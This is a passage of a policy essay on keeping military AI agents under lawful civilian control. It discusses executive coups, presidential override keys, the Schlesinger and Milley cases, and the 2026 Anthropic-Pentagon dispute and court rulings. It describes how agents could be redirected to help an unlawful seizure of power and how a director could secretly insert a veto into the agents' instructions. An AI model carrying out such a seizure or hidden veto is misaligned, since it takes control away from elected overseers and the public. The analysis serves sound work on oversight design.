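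Their argument about secrecy is harder to answer, because a complete copy of the unit's orders would be a valuable target for foreign spies and every additional reader might leak it. The inspectorate could encrypt the copy and require two of its staff to unlock any part. It could also check most traffic without seeing the names of human sources. Some risk would remain, so the committee could reasonably accept a delay of several days before inspectors could read the details of the most sensitive operations. The unit should still send those entries immediately, in encrypted form, so that nobody can rewrite them during the delay.

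Inspection can also help the people who use the systems. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators will not trust a model whose failures nobody has studied, and will work around it in the field. A commander can use an independent tester's findings to decide when to rely on the agents, but a quick approval does not produce those findings.

Oversight also depends on which party controls the legislature, because legislators from the president's own party usually have less reason to investigate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, and that incoming committee chairs have promised many investigations of technology companies and government technology. An inquiry into a command team might have to wait for an election, so the inspectorate should keep the unit's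 logs for at least ten years, under a law that neither the director nor the minister can waive.

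## When the civilian leader or the AI supplier is the danger

Logs and inspectors can expose a team that disobeys the government, but they offer less protection against a team that obeys even unlawful orders. In an executive coup, a head of government unlawfully seizes power while in office, for example by closing the legislature, ignoring the courts or cancelling an election. Such a leader usually needs the armed forces to cooperate, and a team that obeys every order will cooperate.

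On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. The army backed him and surrounded the Congress building. Polls suggested that most Peruvians approved, which made it harder for soldiers to refuse. That November General Jaime Salinas Sedó and a group of officers planned to arrest Fujimori and restore constitutional government, but the plot failed and Salinas went to prison. Anyone who judged soldiers only by their obedience to the president would have to praise the army and condemn Salinas, even though under the constitution that Fujimori had set aside, nobody owed obedience to a usurping government. In 2024 South Korea's assembly avoided a similar shutdown partly because soldiers were slow to carry out their orders.

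### Safeguards that pull in opposite directions

Suppose the president of the invented democracy holds a personal key that can take control of the unit's agents from the director at any moment. If the director leaves agents in a foreign power grid after being ordered to withdraw them, the president can pull them out within minutes. But the same key would let the president use the agents to get into the election commission's computers without having to persuade the director, the engineers or the approval panel.

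A rough calculation shows how close the balance can be. Suppose that each year the team has a 1% chance of attempting some grave defiance, which succeeds half the time, and the president has a 0.5% chance of attempting an executive coup through the unit, which succeeds 30% of the time. Giving the president a personal key cuts the team's success rate to 10% but raises the president's to 90%. If the president could take over only with a judge's consent, the team might succeed 15% of the time, because consent takes a while, and the president 35%, because judges can be deceived.

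| Who can take over the agents | Yearly risk that either succeeds | The same, if the president is as likely to try as the team |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the team | 0.65% | 0.8% |
| The president alone | 0.55% | 1.0% |
| The president with a judge's consent | 0.33% | 0.5% |

All these inputs are guesses. But the personal key helps under one guess about the president and does harm under another, and the right guess may change at each election. Joint control does better under both guesses.

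The president could also hold a weaker key that halts the agents but can't redirect them. This key would work nearly as well against a rebellious director and be much less useful to an unlawful president. Such a president could still use it to switch off the agents that protect the parliament's network, so those agents should be exempt from it.

Protections against the president can also strengthen the team. If the president cannot dismiss the director, and the director alone holds the credentials and may refuse any order that seems unconstitutional, the director would be well placed to stop an executive coup but also to ignore an elected government.

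Davidson and colleagues list heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. They think the most plausible plotter wants much less power at first. A president might therefore have a good reason to ask for a personal key after a real case of defiance, then during a later crisis might think of using it to gain more power.

### Schlesinger and the launch orders of 1974

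In August 1974 President Richard Nixon was about to resign over the Watergate scandal, and people around him worried about his drinking and state of mind. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House, especially an order to launch nuclear weapons. Some accounts say they could check with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger instead. Newspapers reported a version of the story within weeks, and Schlesinger later confirmed the gist, but accounts still differ on exactly what he said and to whom.

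Schlesinger's defenders can point out that he was a civilian whom the Senate had confirmed, and that orders for ordinary military operations already ran through his office. He wanted a second check on orders that might kill millions of people, issued by a president who might not have been fit to give them. Nixon gave no such order, so Schlesinger never overrode him.

But the defence secretary had no legal veto over a nuclear launch, and Schlesinger seems to have secretly given himself something close to one. The Constitution already had a procedure for a president who could not do the job. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, adopted in 1967, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can transfer the president's powers to the vice president by declaring publicly, under their own names, that the president is unable to serve. If the president objects, Congress decides. Schlesinger's reported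 instruction relied on his judgement alone, and neither voters nor Congress could examine it while it was in force. It might also have delayed the response to a Soviet attack by vital minutes.

### Milley in 2020 and 2021

General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was the president's principal military adviser but commanded no troops. In June 2020 President Trump wanted to use active-duty soldiers against protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Milley and Defence Secretary Mark Esper argued against it. Milley also reminded the service chiefs in writing that everyone in the armed forces swears to defend the Constitution. He drafted a letter of resignation but stayed in his post.

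His later actions caused more dispute. In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa wrote that Milley twice telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that the United States was not about to attack. In the first call, on 30 October 2020, Milley promised to warn Li if an attack was coming, according to the book. The second call was on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. That day Milley also gathered senior officers, went over the procedure for launching nuclear weapons and told them that he had to be part of it.

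Milley answered these charges before a Senate committee in September 2021. He said he had coordinated the calls with the defence secretary's office, that intelligence showed the Chinese feared an attack, and that Trump did not intend one. He also said he had only reminded people of the procedure, which already called for consulting the chairman. He denied trying to insert himself into the chain of command and said he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health.

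Critics replied that a general who promises to warn a rival power of an attack is making foreign policy and weakening the president's ability to surprise an enemy. Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary in January 2021, said he had not authorised the call made during his tenure. If Milley told officers to do nothing without him, he also turned his right to give advice into something like a veto.

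Milley's conduct in June 2020 is by far the easiest to defend, because Trump heard the advice and could have rejected it. The calls to Li are harder to judge, because that depends on who knew of them beforehand and how literally Milley meant his promise. At the January meeting, Milley protected civilian control if he only reminded officers of a procedure, but if he added a step to it, he took a decision away from an elected president, however frightening that president seemed.

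Schlesinger and Milley could intervene only because orders passed through people who might listen to them. A government could build a similar check into AI agents by having the agents hold any unusual order until the defence minister confirms it. The check is lawful if a statute requires it and the president knows about it. But a director who quietly adds it to the agents' standing instructions gains a secret veto, even if the director's motives are good.

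### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also interfere with a government's use of its weapons. In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic fought over this in public and in two courts. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts, setting out what neither side disputed.

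American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had raised no security objection to those limits, and had cleared the company for top-secret work while they were in force.

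In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

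The two sides met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats conflict, because declaring a company a supply chain risk treats it as a danger to national security, while using the Act treats it as essential.

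Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not in good conscience agree. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, accusing the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth wrote that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal papers are dated 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

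### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases because the department had used two statutes. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave a company's financial losses less weight than the danger of having a court manage the department's AI purchases in wartime.

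On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on nearly all its claims. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Michael had warned in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department had it. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had failed to give the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also wrote that the department could still buy AI from any supplier it chose.

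Less than a month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But he thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft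 Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and had not meant to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

The courts also drew different conclusions from the same facts. Lin found that the limits in the defence contract were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority in Washington thought Anthropic could enforce them by training the next model. Both can be true, because a supplier that cannot alter a model already in use still shapes its replacement. The evidence that Anthropic had done this against the government's wishes is weak. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is critical of the ruling and notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited. In the case Lin discusses, a public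 health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided by early December, so the Washington designation stands.

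Other suppliers accepted broader terms. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. According to the extracts it published, the contract allows all lawful purposes, cites existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons, and lets OpenAI keep its own safety filters. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei reportedly called the arrangement "safety theater". The eight companies that agreed in May to supply classified networks presumably accepted the lawful-use clause too, since Hegseth's order requires it, but their full contracts are not public.

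### Did a company overrule the government?

In the department's view, it did, because voters elect a president, the president and Congress decide how the country fights, and a company that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgement above theirs. Michael wrote after the September ruling that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no private company could insert its opinions into the chain of command. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier of essential systems keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what will work. Thayer also filed a brief in Washington supporting the government.

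A disputed claim by Michael supports this reading. He said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits. The company may have meant this as extra flexibility, but no government should have to call a supplier for permission during a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, and Lin found no sign that it had tried to stop anything.

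On the other reading, a seller stated its terms, and the buyer rejected them and went elsewhere. Anthropic did not switch anything off or slow down an operation, and it offered to help with its own replacement. The government tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with the company at all, which Lin found that the statute did not allow. Those who worry about executive coups can add that an unlawful president would want both of the disputed uses, since one is watching the whole population and the other is killing without asking soldiers to do it.

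The record fits this second reading better. The department took longer to remove Claude from its systems than Hegseth had ordered, but that was because the department itself depended on it, and elected officials got the policy they had chosen. The limit therefore protected the public less than Anthropic's supporters might hope. It applied only to Claude, so a president who wanted the prohibited uses could ask a different company.

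Michael's more recent description of the dispute is doubtful. On 20 November, in a CNBC interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic does not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. RedState, which is critical of the company, reports that Anthropic did permit weapons development. The two limits in the court record include neither activity, and the military used Claude to rank targets in Iran.

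### Three powers of a supplier

A supplier that refuses to sell does not take control of policy from a government that has alternatives. After Pfizer barred the use of its drugs in executions in 2016, American states that wanted to keep the death penalty looked for other drugs and other methods. Pfizer had made the policy harder to carry out, but legislators still decided it. A supplier has more power when nobody else can provide the product. For example, the sole developer of the best military AI could threaten to withhold its next model unless a government ended a war. The main protection is to buy from several companies. A contract can also guarantee the government's right to keep running a model it already has for, say, two years after a dispute begins.

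A contract that limits use gives the supplier more influence, because the limit continues after the sale. But the government has read the terms and can reject them, renegotiate them, or dispute their meaning in court. Refusals trained into a model are similar if the supplier discloses them openly, since the ministry can test the model before accepting it. Contract terms become dangerous when they leave the company to decide something during an operation, as the alleged telephone arrangement would have done. A better rule is to require complete terms before the fighting starts.

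A supplier that can alter or disable a system in use is a serious threat to civilian control, because it can change the outcome of an operation before the government can respond and might pass the change off as a fault. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX, over parts of the front during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even if the report was wrong, the Ukrainian government depended on a foreign businessman's decision because he controlled a service that its army was using.

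This power would be just as useful to an unlawful president. If the developer can access the agents remotely, the president need only press one chief executive to change whom they obey, rather than win over the unit. A ministry should therefore run its model on computers the supplier cannot access, and audit every update. During argument in the Washington case, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry about hidden behaviour is fair, but it applies to Anthropic's competitors too, as the government conceded in California.

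The Washington ruling also creates a problem for people who want AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Davidson and colleagues recommend writing such refusals into government contracts and enforcing them technically, so that a leader acting alone cannot remove them. Under the majority's reading of the statute, a supplier that does this is manipulating its product, and a defence secretary who finds a security risk can exclude it. Congress could fix this by exempting restrictions that the supplier discloses before the sale. The department could still refuse to buy the model, but it could not call the company a security threat because of restrictions the company had disclosed.

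### Laws on use, judges and approval by two branches

A contract that permits all lawful uses restricts only what the law restricts, so the obvious remedy is for the legislature to write the limits itself, which would bind every supplier equally. Amodei's point about surveillance shows the gap in current law. American police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from data brokers without one. Several thousand AI agents could turn such records into a file on every citizen. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would bar the defence department from using AI for mass domestic surveillance and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation.

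Opponents fear that such limits would slow the military down. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that slow purchasing and a military culture resistant to change are the real obstacles to adopting AI, rather than worries about ethics. He wants rules because an army needs weapons that work as intended. After American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the military largely took the system out of action for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. A ban on autonomous killing could still become a serious handicap if an enemy's drones reacted faster than people could, so Congress should have to renew it every few years. A ban on mass domestic surveillance carries much less military risk and could be permanent.

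A statute's weakness is that the president's own officials apply it, often in secret. Requiring a judge's approval before the AI agents act at home would involve someone outside the executive branch. The United States already has a model in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 after learning that agencies had spied on Americans. Its judges usually hear only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four. A court for AI operations would need access to the unit's logs and a lawyer to argue against each request.

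The invented unit could be required to get a judge's approval before its agents collect data on citizens in bulk, enter a domestic network without its owner's consent, or fly armed drones inside the country. In an emergency, the minister might be allowed to start a purely defensive operation first and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge refused, the agents would have to delete what they had collected. Drone strikes should have no such exception, because a later ruling cannot undo them.

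The strictest proposals would require two branches of government to agree. In nuclear policy, a weaker 2017 proposal by the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defence secretary certify that a launch order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal. This would guard against confusion or a sudden impulse, but the president can dismiss both officials. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced several times would instead forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised one, a requirement the president could not avoid by dismissing anyone.

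A similar rule for AI should cover a few decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as changing whom the agents obey, removing their refusals, or taking control of them from the director. The executive would keep control of defence against foreign attacks, since a legislature cannot vote quickly enough to respond to a network intrusion. If the branches disagreed, none of the decisions covered by the rule could go ahead.

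Who should give the second consent depends on the constitution. In the United States, a committee of Congress probably could not approve individual operations. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by the vote of one chamber, and any president would also cite the constitutional role of commander-in-chief. A judge's warrant, or an authorisation passed in advance as a law, has a stronger legal basis. In a parliamentary system the prime minister normally leads the majority, so requiring its vote adds little protection. There the second consent should come from a judge or the leader of the opposition. By contrast, Fujimori had no majority in Peru's Congress, and could not have obtained its consent to close it with troops in 1992.

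Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but they think safeguards can also prevent the opportunity that might first tempt a leader to try. A president is unlikely to welcome new limits, and a legislature run by the president's party may not impose them. Having the limits take effect only after the next election would help, because neither party would know whose president they would restrain, and each would have reason to consider that the president could come from the other party.
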